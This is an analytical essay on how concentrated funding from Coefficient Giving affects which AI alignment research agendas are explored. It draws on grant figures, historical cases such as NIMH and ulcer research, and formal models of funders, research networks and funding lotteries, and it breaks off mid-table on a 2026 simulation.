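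That team has since grown, though it is unclear by how much. In 2026 Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across the whole organization, including global health and farm animal welfare. At least four people joined the technical safety team between January and May, including Erin Robertson, who had founded a charity that trains AI safety researchers, and Ben Bateman, the team's chief of staff. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people were investigating AI safety grants full-time across all funders worldwide.

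AI policy groups have also had a change of leadership at Coefficient. In July 2026 it put Caleb Watney, who had led a think tank it funded, in charge of its work on US AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

### Whether the money moved with the people

Technical safety grants rose 3.4-fold in 2025, the first full year under Favaloro and the year Oehlsen took over AI. Coefficient's combined total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million to $351 million. If those totals include all the technical grants, the rest grew 59 percent, from $122 million to $194 million. Oehlsen oversaw that work too, so her arrival alone doesn't explain why technical grants grew so much faster. Favaloro's team had a new lead, new staff and a large call for proposals.

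The next increase came without a change in leadership. Coefficient expected the combined total to pass $1 billion in 2026, almost three times the 2025 figure, and committed $352 million in August alone. Favaloro and Oehlsen were still in the same jobs, but they had more staff and a faster approval process, and Good Ventures was eager to spend more.

The years before 2024 are harder to assess because no consistent data series covers technical grants. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that grants for all catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the program staff only doubled, so each person was handling about 3.5 times as much money. Berger thought the organization had hired too slowly and lacked the staff to take the opportunities that followed the surge of interest in AI.

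Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, then lifted the pause early in 2023 and raised the standard that grants had to meet. A laboratory refused a grant in that period could easily have blamed a new officer for a decision made for budget reasons.

The donors were also becoming more involved. In the same letter, published in March 2024, Berger wrote that some decisions his staff would recently have made on their own would now reflect input from Tuna and Moskovitz. He expected them to keep giving staff an appropriate level of deference. Less than three months later, Good Ventures announced its withdrawal from several areas. A forum reader had asked Berger for concrete examples of the donors' influence on grants, but had received no answer three months later. The clearest loss of funding in 2024 therefore followed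 a change in the donors' involvement and did not require any program officer to leave.

### Two cases from outside AI

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to fields of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. They compared the fields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields afterward. Other scientists published about 8 percent more, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many of these authors had not worked in the field before.

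Few of the dead scientists had controlled grants or journals, so they could rarely have used them to keep newcomers out. The economists concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, which resembles anticipatory conformity. If a program officer's known opinions discourage some proposals, those proposals might arrive after the officer leaves, while the laboratories closest to the officer struggle.

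But the dead scientists were not funders, and their fields had many sources of money, while newcomers to alignment research would still need the same funder to pay them. The deaths also came at times unrelated to the state of the research, which is why the comparison gives evidence about cause. Program officers, however, usually choose when to leave, and their employer chooses who replaces them. If Coefficient's spending changes after a handover, its leaders may have picked the new person because they had already decided on the change.

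The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) is more like a dominant funder. Thomas Insel directed it from 2002 to 2015, with a budget of well over $1 billion a year. Researchers had long organized their studies around the diagnoses in the standard American psychiatric manual, such as schizophrenia and depression. Insel thought these labels grouped together patients with different underlying problems. Under him, the institute developed the Research Domain Criteria, which organize research around functions such as fear, reward and memory. In 2013 he announced that the institute would move its research away from the manual's categories. He also required clinical trials to test how a treatment works as well as whether it does. *Nature* reported in 2017 that the number of clinical trials funded by the institute fell by 45 percent between 2009 and 2015.

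Insel later told Wired that the research he had supported, which he estimated had cost $20 billion, had produced many good papers but had not reduced suicide or hospital stays. His successors still kept the framework. Bruce Cuthbert, who had led its development, ran the institute for most of a year before Joshua Gordon took over in 2016. In 2019 the institute expanded the framework to cover movement.

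NIMH changed its research agenda midway through one director's term and kept the new one after he left, which suggests that a large funder's agenda does not always change when its leaders do. A written framework, with staff and grants already committed to it, may be harder to reverse than one officer's unwritten preferences. NIMH also has panels of outside scientists score applications, so a single employee's departure matters less there than at Coefficient. The NIMH case is therefore a better guide to the effects of replacing Coefficient's chief executive than to those of replacing a program officer.

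### New people or new evidence

Coefficient says it spent more on technical safety because AI changed. According to Berger's letter for 2025, his staff saw early that year that more capable models were making safety experiments more tractable. The field now mainly lacked money and talent rather than useful research approaches. If this explanation is right, almost any competent lead would have increased the budget.

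Berger had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and policy, and wrote that he had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. When he became sole chief executive, a forum reader worried that spending on catastrophic risks might fall. Instead, he oversaw the largest expansion of that spending, and he said AI's continued progress had changed his mind.

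Evidence doesn't explain the delay, though, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and technical safety grants were still only about $46 million two years later. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy admitted that it had spent too slowly and said it was now catching up. Berger, who wrote the review, blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with earlier technical grants. He also thought the staff had been too slow to revise their views as AI progress raised the likely returns. Favaloro had taken over the portfolio only after the search for a senior outsider with technical experience failed.

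The admission is credible because it is against the funder's interest, although a hiring problem is more comfortable to admit than bad judgment. It also suggests that both explanations apply. AI progress made a larger technical program worthwhile, but staffing problems and past disappointment delayed it. Coefficient Giving later said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had funded some technical work in the meantime, but that fund was far too small to make up the difference.

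Individual people probably mattered more in the early years, when there was less evidence. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), Berger credited Karnofsky with leading the organization to put much more weight on catastrophic risks. Moskovitz wrote that other advisers likely would not have mentioned AI to him and Tuna. People tend to be generous about departing colleagues, but Berger's early doubts make it plausible that Karnofsky made a difference. A funder advised in 2015 by someone with similar doubts might have stayed out of the field for years.

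Two program officers will often agree about a laboratory whose experiments have succeeded, even if they started with different opinions of it. They are more likely to disagree about a mathematical theory of agents that may take ten years to produce anything testable, because each has to rely on prior opinion. Laboratories with that kind of agenda therefore have the most to lose, and sometimes the most to gain, when their program officer leaves.

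## One judge or several: models of accepting and abandoning research lines

A laboratory that loses its program officer's support is safer if a second funder, with its own opinion of the work, can take over. But each extra funder also gives a poor agenda another chance to get money. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in general terms. It assumes that judges sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and examines how their arrangement affects the errors of the whole system. In a polyarchy, any judge can accept a project alone, while in a hierarchy, every level must approve it.

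### Three funders and one agenda

Suppose a funder backs a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Now suppose there are three such funders, who judge independently, and any one of them can fund an agenda alone. A good agenda goes unfunded only if all three refuse it, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so it is funded with probability 0.936. A bad agenda is funded with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. If all three must agree, the probability of funding is 0.6³ = 0.216 for a good agenda and 0.2³ = 0.008 for a bad one.

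Several judges therefore save more good agendas but also fund more bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common good agendas are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 of 100 proposals are good, one funder backs 12 good agendas and 16 bad ones, while three separate funders together back about 19 good ones and 39 bad ones. The three funders do better only if the benefit of funding a good agenda is more than about 3.4 times the loss from funding a bad one. That could easily be true if bad agendas only waste money, but it is less likely if some do harm.

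These figures assume that the three funders can pay for everything they like, which comes to about 58 grants instead of 28. If they could pay for only 28, split equally, and each in turn chose at random among the unfunded proposals it liked, they would support about 11 good agendas. That is slightly fewer than the single funder supports, because the earlier funders would already have taken some of the good agendas from the pool. So in this example the benefit comes from additional money as well as additional judges. Splitting the budget would still give every good agenda some chance of funding, including the eight that the single funder misjudged.

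A committee is a compromise between the two extremes. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when evaluation is costly. If two of the three funders must approve, a good agenda is approved with probability 0.648 and a bad one with probability 0.104, both better than with one funder. With 25 independent judges and a threshold of 10 approvals, the probabilities would be about 0.987 and 0.017.

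Sah (1991) points out that unreliable judges can in theory form a completely reliable system only if there are infinitely many of them, at infinite cost. Alignment research would run out of qualified judges much sooner. One observer of the field's grantmaking thought that only a few dozen people can seriously assess an ambitious proposal. If so, a panel of 25 would occupy most of them.

The case in which everyone must agree also applies to a single funder with several layers of approval. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator, a senior colleague and the donor can each stop a grant. This probably excludes fewer good agendas than the example suggests, because the senior colleague relies on the investigator's write-up. Still, Coefficient's move to requiring only one approval besides the investigator's should lead it to accept more agendas, both good and bad.

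Suppose an agenda needs an initial grant and two renewals, and funders judge it afresh each time. If it depends on one funder, a good agenda survives with probability 0.216 and a bad one with probability 0.008. If any one of three funders can pay each time, the probabilities are 0.820 and 0.116. The repeated reviews remove most of the bad agendas that the three funders accept at the start, while most of the good ones survive. This works only if later reviews bring new information. If each funder repeated its first verdict, almost half the bad agendas would receive all three grants.

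Centralization also makes outcomes depend more on who the judge is. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time when fewer people can appoint them. A very capable person at the center does a lot of good, and a poor one presumably a lot of harm. Appointing a new officer at a dominant funder is a similar gamble, because no other judge's decisions offset that officer's.

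### Funders who make the same mistakes

Three funders who went to the same conferences and trust the same researchers will tend to misjudge the same agendas. To model this, suppose that with probability *c* all three reach one shared verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. The number *c* is then the correlation between any two funders' verdicts on agendas of the same quality. The chance that at least one of them backs a good agenda is

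0.6*c* + 0.936(1 − *c*)

and the other figures change in the same way.

| Rule | Good agenda, independent funders | Bad agenda, independent funders | Good agenda, correlation 0.5 | Bad agenda, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Any one of three | 0.936 | 0.488 | 0.768 | 0.344 |
| Two of three | 0.648 | 0.104 | 0.624 | 0.152 |
| All three | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.408 | 0.104 |

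At a correlation of 0.5, half the benefit of the extra funders disappears, and so do half the extra bad grants. At a correlation of 1, the three funders are in effect one judge. Counting funders can therefore overstate how many independent opinions a field has, especially if several donors share advisers.

Funders can also reach correlated verdicts by learning sensibly from one another. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of research on social networks, gives an example in which people guess whether a bag contains more red or more blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then announces a guess that everyone later in line can hear. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels or outweighs the fourth person's own draw. The fourth person therefore also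 says "red", and so does everyone afterward, even if most of the later draws are blue. Economists call this an information cascade.

The same thing can happen with grants. Using the earlier probabilities, suppose that 20 percent of proposals are good and that a funder will pay for any with at least a 30 percent chance of being good. If the first funder likes a proposal, that chance rises to 43 percent, so it pays. But if the first funder refuses, a second, equally skilled funder that knows this will put the chance at only 27 percent even if it likes the proposal, so it refuses too. A third funder can work out that the second would have refused whatever it thought of the proposal, so the third learns nothing from that refusal. It makes the same calculation as the second and also refuses.

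All three funders acted reasonably, yet the proposal does no better than if the first had been the only one. In laboratory experiments, groups have mostly behaved as the theory predicts. According to Zollman, though, some people ignored the earlier announcements and followed their own draws, which gave useful information to those after them. A small funder would similarly inform the field by recording its opinion before learning Coefficient's decision.

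### Learning from results

The funders in these examples judge a proposal without learning from how the research turns out. Bandit models include that learning. They are named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about each one only by playing it. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and trying the others exploration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains that scientists face the same choice when they decide whether to keep working on the leading hypothesis or test a new one.

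The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled groups of people who face this choice and can see some of each other's results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applied their model to science, starting with an example of four medical researchers.

The researchers know the old treatment well but are unsure whether a new one is better. Their initial probabilities that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so two of them test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it. Each trial had a 0.4 probability of this result if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Everyone hears about both trials and multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. Even the most hopeful researcher's probability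 falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so nobody tests the new treatment again.

Further work on the old treatment gives no evidence about the new one, so the researchers never discover their mistake. Two misleading results like these would occur 16 percent of the time. If the most hopeful researcher had known only about their own trial, they would still have given the new treatment a probability of about 0.56 and run another trial.

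In the computer simulations, the old method succeeds half the time and the new one is slightly better, but the simulated researchers don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random beliefs. In each round they use the method they favor, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A simulation ends when everyone has gone back to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

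Zollman compared three kinds of network, running each 10,000 times. In a cycle, researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbors' results. A wheel adds one researcher who sees everyone's results and whose results everyone sees. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. Researchers found the better method most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel and least often in the complete network, but the complete network was the fastest.

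A search of every possible network of up to six people showed the same pattern. Depending on the network, six-person groups found the better method roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time and took an average of a few hundred to more than a thousand rounds. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few connections that removing any one of them would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks had all or nearly all the possible connections.

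This is because a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people in a sparse network. When only one researcher was still using the new method, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to have nobody using it in the next round.

This work also bears on whether concentrated influence is harmful in itself. Bala and Goyal had shown that an infinitely long line of people who see only their neighbors is certain to settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their beliefs. If they added a small "royal family" whom everybody could see, the group could settle on the worse one. But in Zollman's simulations, the complete network, where nobody is more prominent than anyone else, did worse than the wheel. The number of connections predicted success, but how unequally they were distributed did not. Success in this model depends on how many people change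 their minds on the same evidence, whether or not it comes from one source.

In a later version of the model, published in 2010, Zollman let the researchers be unsure about both methods and consider any success rate between 0 and 1. The results were similar. Researchers with strong initial opinions could also protect a group from giving up too early, because a few bad results did not change their minds. But when researchers were very stubborn and also poorly connected, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

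Zollman concluded that a research community needs *transient diversity*. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines this as a period in which a community explores rival theories in parallel long enough to identify the best one, then converges on it. Too little diversity leads a community to abandon good ideas, while permanent diversity keeps some people working on bad ones indefinitely.

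Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. For decades some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, and others blamed acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most researchers to drop the bacterial theory. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they cause most ulcers. In this account, one large and apparently careful study led the field to abandon the right answer for about a generation, regardless of who paid for the research.

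### How narrow the effect is

Zollman (2007) stated that the three networks rank in the same order at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this over a much wider range of settings. They varied the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per researcher in each round from 1 to 6,000, and the group size from 4 to 100. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

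Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 0.501 and the worse method's at 0.5. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage of the cycle over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the better method's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better method 99.12 percent of the time and the cycle 100 percent, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

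The result is so sensitive because a smaller difference in success rates takes many more trials to detect. The usual rule of thumb for ruling out chance is a difference of two standard errors. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.501 from 0.5 by this rule takes about a million trials, while distinguishing 0.525 from 0.5 takes about 1,600. Ten researchers who all test the new method run 10,000 trials per round, so they can usually recognize it almost immediately if its success rate is 0.525. If the rate is 0.501, chance can mislead them for a long time.

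In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, sharing less never made groups less accurate, but it did make them slower, usually for no benefit. It improved accuracy most in small groups that collected little data and compared nearly equal methods. Alignment research is similar in some respects, because the field is small and short of decisive results. That makes early abandonment a more serious risk there than in most of the settings tested. But Rosenstock and colleagues caution that the model is too simplified for anyone to say with confidence which real communities it represents.

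They also found it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They preferred having researchers who keep investigating both methods, and requiring stronger evidence before dropping either one.

### Other ways to keep a method alive

Keeping people ignorant of each other's results is only one way to produce transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different influences, including errors in passing on information and people's reluctance to change their habits, help groups because they maintain this diversity. In later versions of the bandit model, a mild tendency to ignore unwelcome evidence helps, and so does moderate distrust between two subgroups. Stronger forms of either can split the group permanently.

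Few of these would make good policies. Nobody would deliberately hire biased researchers or encourage distrust, and a rule against sharing results would slow work on easy problems as well as hard ones. A large funder is well placed to use more practical methods, such as reserving some money for less promising approaches or choosing by lottery among proposals that reviewers cannot confidently rank.

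Some evidence suggests that real laboratories already explore deliberately. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo (2025) studied nearly a million experimental trials on more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. The trials came from structural biology laboratories, which work out the shapes of molecules such as proteins. The laboratories' choices resembled a rule that adds a bonus to a project's estimated value when that value is uncertain. With this rule, a project with an estimated value of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.2 would rank above a well-understood one worth 0.6. In Zhuo's simulations, the laboratories would have been substantially less productive without this exploration. However, they could observe many clear successes and failures, which alignment researchers mostly cannot.

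What people share also matters. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates people who keep two rival theories in mind and can share either what each theory predicts or how strongly they favor each one. Its example is the old debate about burning, in which the phlogiston theory held that a burning substance releases something and so becomes lighter, while the oxygen theory held that it absorbs something and becomes heavier.

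In one experiment, the oxygen theory was right, but only half the people could observe changes in mass. The other half observed how much gas the substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. When people shared only the theories' predictions, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the mass observers favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

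Here sharing opinions led to the right answer because the people with the decisive evidence influenced those without it, so independent judgment is not always better. If Coefficient's staff know something important about a laboratory that smaller funders cannot find out, those funders may do well to follow Coefficient's lead. They also risk following it when its staff know no more than they do.

### From researchers' beliefs to a funder's money

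Zollman's model does not include funding, and his researchers work on whatever they think best. Other researchers have built simulations that include funding, but applying Zollman's result to a dominant funder requires the added assumption that the funder's beliefs determine all the allocations, so that researchers work on the method the funder favors even if they think another is better.

Having one funder decide for everyone would be worse than the complete network. Researchers who see all the same results still start with different opinions, so some of them are likely to try the new method. If each of ten researchers has an even chance of initially favoring it, the chance that none of them tries it is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 2 if one funder with the same even chance decides for all ten. Zollman's four medical researchers give an average probability of 0.4975 that the new treatment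 is better. A funder that adopted this average would pay all four to work on the old treatment and would never get the evidence that could change its mind.

The assumption is too strong for alignment research today. Funders other than Coefficient supplied about 28 percent of the listed grants in 2025, and AI companies pay for their own research. Coefficient's staff also have differing opinions, although they need their colleagues' agreement and the donors' money. In the model, even one researcher who keeps testing an unpopular method can eventually rescue it, provided others see the results. A small funder can therefore matter more than its share of the money suggests, as long as it doesn't copy the large one.

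The funder must also be *myopic*, meaning that it pays only for what looks best now. Coefficient doesn't behave like this, since it has funded evaluations, AI control and mathematical approaches at the same time. Suppose a funder always kept one of ten researchers on a method it doubted, with each researcher running 1,000 trials per round. Telling a success rate of 0.501 from one of 0.5 would take about 1,000 rounds, instead of 100 if all ten worked on the method. The funder would learn slowly, but it would not make a permanent mistake. One funder with a firm policy of exploration could therefore protect a doubtful agenda better than several myopic funders that agree.

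The model also assumes that each method has a fixed success rate and that researchers can recognize a success. In alignment research, a method that fails on today's AI systems may work on later ones, or the reverse. This makes it riskier to abandon a method permanently, but it also gives funders a reason to reconsider abandoned methods. A funder that supports both methods will not learn which is better unless some result can distinguish them.

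Finally, work on the favored method must provide no evidence about the neglected one. Alignment agendas often don't meet this condition. An experiment on whether a model deceives its overseers can be informative for both interpretability and AI control, regardless of which agenda it was funded under. A funder is most likely to keep a mistaken belief about an agenda when nobody else will fund it and other experiments don't test it. This risk is greater for a long-term mathematical theory than for tests of deception, which AI companies have their own reasons to develop.

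## How central funding shapes which approaches a field explores

In the bandit models, researchers choose between methods that everyone already knows about, but in alignment research the best approach may be one that nobody has tried. Another family of models represents research as a search across a map, and one of them includes a funder that decides who gets to search.

### Research as a map

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) introduced this kind of map, called an epistemic landscape. It covers one research topic. Each point is an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Similar approaches lie close together. Two ways of testing whether a model deceives its overseers would be neighbors, for example, and a mathematical theory of agents would be far from both. The height of a point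 is the scientific value of what a researcher would learn by taking that approach. Nobody can see the whole map, so researchers look for more valuable approaches near those that they or others have already tried.

Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model represented research approaches as 10,201 squares on a map with two hills. They compared "followers", who prefer squares that others have visited, with "mavericks", who avoid them. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, while ten followers never did. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable approaches explored from 17 to 28 percent, which seemed to show that mavericks also make followers more productive.

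That conclusion depended on an error in the original code, which Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move to an equally good one. On flat ground, a lone follower therefore took one step and then moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. With the error corrected, ten followers found both peaks in 79 percent of runs, and ten mavericks did so in 75 percent. Adding 50 mavericks to 100 followers did not help the followers, whose share of the valuable approaches fell from 23 to 21 percent.

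Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged maps, on which the value of one choice depends on many others. When neighboring points had unrelated values, copying other people's successes made no difference. On a smoother map, copying cut one search from about 994 steps to 508. They concluded that the benefit of dividing up research depends on the shape of the map, which scientists may have no way of knowing. Later, *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015) found a benefit with one restriction, and *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen 2016) found one only when the problems were hard enough. Alignment is probably hard enough, but these models don't show that every field needs more mavericks.

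### Avin's simulated funder

Researchers in those models go wherever they like. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, made them apply for grants from a central funder.

Each simulated scientist works on one square for two to seven years, then adds the square's height to the field's running total and applies to move to the highest neighboring square. Newcomers apply to work on randomly scattered squares. The funder picks roughly one in five candidates, enough to replace the scientists who have just finished, and the rest leave the simulation. The simulation runs for 50 years. There is one scientist for every 200 squares and one hill for every 100, so a map of 100 by 100 squares has 50 scientists and 100 hills.

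The map changes as people work. Once a project is finished, its square is worth nothing, because discovering the same thing twice adds little. A major discovery, worth more than 70 percent of the highest point on the map, also lowers the value of the squares around it and creates a new hill at a random location.

Avin compared five ways of choosing whom to fund. The last two columns give the results on large maps with all of these changes.

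| Rule | Whom the funder picks | Total value | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Candidates on the highest squares anywhere | High | Few |
| Peer review | Candidates on the highest squares close to past or present work | Low | Many |
| Incumbents only | Scientists it already funds | Low | All |
| Lottery | Candidates drawn at random | High | Few |
| Mixed | Half by peer review, half by lottery among candidates too far from past work to judge | High | Few |

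The lottery did about as well as a funder with perfect knowledge, which no real funder could have. The perfectly informed funder probably lost its advantage because it sent many scientists to the same hills, where one person's discovery reduced the value of everyone else's work. When the only change was that finished projects lost their value, the perfectly informed funder did best.

Peer review did badly because the funder could judge only projects within two squares of earlier work. Avin based this limit on a study of real grant proposals, in which reviewers scored proposals highest when about half of their key terms were new to the literature. Scores dropped steeply once more than 70 percent were new. Avin estimated that a project three or more squares from past work would be almost impossible to fund.

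The area within two squares of a scientist contains 21 squares, so the funder can judge at most 10.5 percent of the map at the start. New hills can appear anywhere, so the funder can't see most of the early ones. On a map of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat peer review when the funder could see two or three squares from past work. The mixed rule still beat peer review at four or five squares, when the funder could initially judge up to a third or a half of the map.

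The choice of rule made a substantial difference only on maps of at least 100 by 100 squares. An earlier version of the study, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, found the lottery slightly behind on a map of 50 by 50 squares and far ahead on one of 500 by 500. On the small map, peer review also did worse than keeping the incumbents, possibly because it crowded scientists around fashionable projects.

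These comparisons average only five runs per rule, and Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealized model. Some funders have tried similar rules. New Zealand's Health Research Council, for example, began piloting a "gated" lottery, in which proposals must pass a check before they enter the draw.

### When the best-looking project does worse than chance

In a single round, a funder should beat a lottery if its estimates are at all informative. Suppose it picks the candidate it rates highest out of five, and its estimates have a correlation of ρ with the true values. If both are normally distributed, its choice will on average be worth 1.16ρ standard deviations more than a random one, or 0.58 standard deviations more at a correlation of 0.5.

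The lottery can catch up in later rounds, as the best familiar projects run out. Suppose the funder can judge five projects, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the many projects it cannot judge are worth 3.5 on average. Funding the two best familiar projects yields 9, while funding two unfamiliar ones at random yields an average of 7. But over five grants, the familiar projects yield 15 and the unfamiliar ones average 17.5. A mixed rule can do well because it combines the best familiar projects with random draws. Here, funding the top two and drawing the other three at random yields an average of 19.5.

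Choosing the projects that look best therefore does worse than choosing at random when the funder can judge only a small part of a large range of possible projects, the good ones in that part run out, and new opportunities appear elsewhere. This result also depends on the assumptions in Avin's model that good projects are common, every project succeeds, and none does harm. Random grants would do much worse in a field where most unfamiliar ideas were worthless or dangerous.

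Avin's model also assumes that scientists are equally able and gain nothing from experience. This makes renewals look worse than they are, because a real laboratory builds up skills and equipment that a newcomer lacks. Avin does not extend the results to funders that back people rather than projects, and Coefficient's general support for Redwood was closer to backing people. Still, the model shows that a funder can keep renewing productive grantees, each of whom has found the best work close to their current approach, while the field misses better work elsewhere.

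### Selection without conformity

A funder can also narrow a field without any grantee trying to please it. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors prescribed them widely, believing they prevented heart attacks, until a large trial in 1989 showed that they made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

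Researchers had disagreed from the start about how to test heart-rhythm drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard looked at whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle looked at whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed a possibly deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he received their money, but the money helped him publish a great deal and become influential, and his way of measuring success gradually became standard.

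Holman and Bruner built this process into a version of Zollman's model. Twenty researchers compare a drug that truly works 45 percent of the time with no treatment, which works 50 percent of the time. Each researcher has a slightly different way of measuring success, and some of these make the drug look better than it is. One round goes as follows:

1. The company gives extra trials to every researcher whose method would show the drug working more than 48 percent of the time.
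2. Each researcher tests whichever option he or she currently thinks is better. Without company money, a researcher runs 50 to 100 trials.
3. Researchers update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. Occasionally one researcher leaves, with a probability of 2 percent per round. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.

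Suppose that five of the 20 researchers use methods that favor the drug, and everyone runs 75 trials. A newcomer then has a 25 percent chance of learning one of those methods. If the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the five, the chance rises to about 44 percent, even though the money never changes any researcher's method or how they weigh evidence. In the simulations, even small grants made the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants made it less likely still. Grants had no such effect when all the researchers started out measuring success in the same way.

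A second, independent funder can make this bias worse. Suppose it funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials. A researcher who would normally run 60 qualifies if the company pays for 20 more, while an equally productive colleague without company money does not. In the simulations, this policy increased the bias, whereas ignoring company-funded trials when judging productivity improved the outcome.

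Unlike a drug company, Coefficient and Good Ventures do not profit when an agenda looks successful, but the same process could occur if a program officer sincerely preferred one method. Tests of current models, like measurements of a heartbeat, give results quickly, while it may take years to learn whether a theory applies to far more capable systems. In 2024, most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money was going to evaluations and benchmarking. If that had continued, evaluation researchers would have had more staff, papers and newcomers to train. Smaller funders that judged applicants by their output could then have reinforced Open Philanthropy's choice without meaning to.

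Grantees selected for views they already held could truthfully report feeling no pressure. Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy funds many people who disagree with it is some evidence against selection by opinion, but weaker evidence against selection by research method. To distinguish selection from conformity, one could compare grantees' views before their first grant with their current views and with those of rejected applicants. If grantees conform, their views should move toward the funder's after they receive funding, but if the funder selects them, their views should differ from rejected applicants' views from the start.

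### Which laboratories leave successors

A field can become more cautious even if no funder prefers caution. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulated 100 laboratories, about half doing conservative work and half risky work. A conservative project succeeded 80 percent of the time and earned one unit of credit. A risky one usually failed but earned 2 to 20 units when it succeeded, depending on the simulation, and some risky laboratories were much better than others. In each round, an old laboratory closed and a student from a highly successful one opened a new laboratory of the same type.

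This often favored risky research. In one set of simulations, where a risky success was worth 10 units, risky laboratories earned about 0.5 units per round on average, compared with 0.8 for conservative ones, yet each type took over equally often. This was because only the most successful laboratories had successors, and the best risky ones could earn up to 1.8 units per round. Tougher competition helped risky work for the same reason, although it may also make individual scientists more cautious when they choose projects.

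In O'Connor's model, risky work did worse when success was hard to pass on. A student from a conservative laboratory could repeat its methods and do equally well, but a brilliant risk-taker's student who had to start with a new idea was likely to have only average success, and the line of laboratories died out. O'Connor presents this as a possible cause of conservatism and does not measure how strong it is in real science.

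An alignment team that tests models for deception can teach its procedures to new staff within months, but a researcher who has an unusual mathematical insight may not be able to teach others to have the next one. A funder that expands whichever groups train the most productive successors may therefore favor work that is easy to teach over work that matters more. It can partly avoid this by funding risky new projects directly, without expecting them to come from students of previously successful researchers.

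### Simulations from 2026

Two newer simulations test related ideas, though neither includes a dominant funder. In *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models play researchers, peer reviewers and funding panels over ten simulated years. Some researchers stay with familiar topics, some move to distant ones, and "cautious explorers" often move to nearby ones.

| Type of researcher | Papers accepted | Chance of a high-impact paper | Still active in year 10 |
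|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with familiar topics | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |
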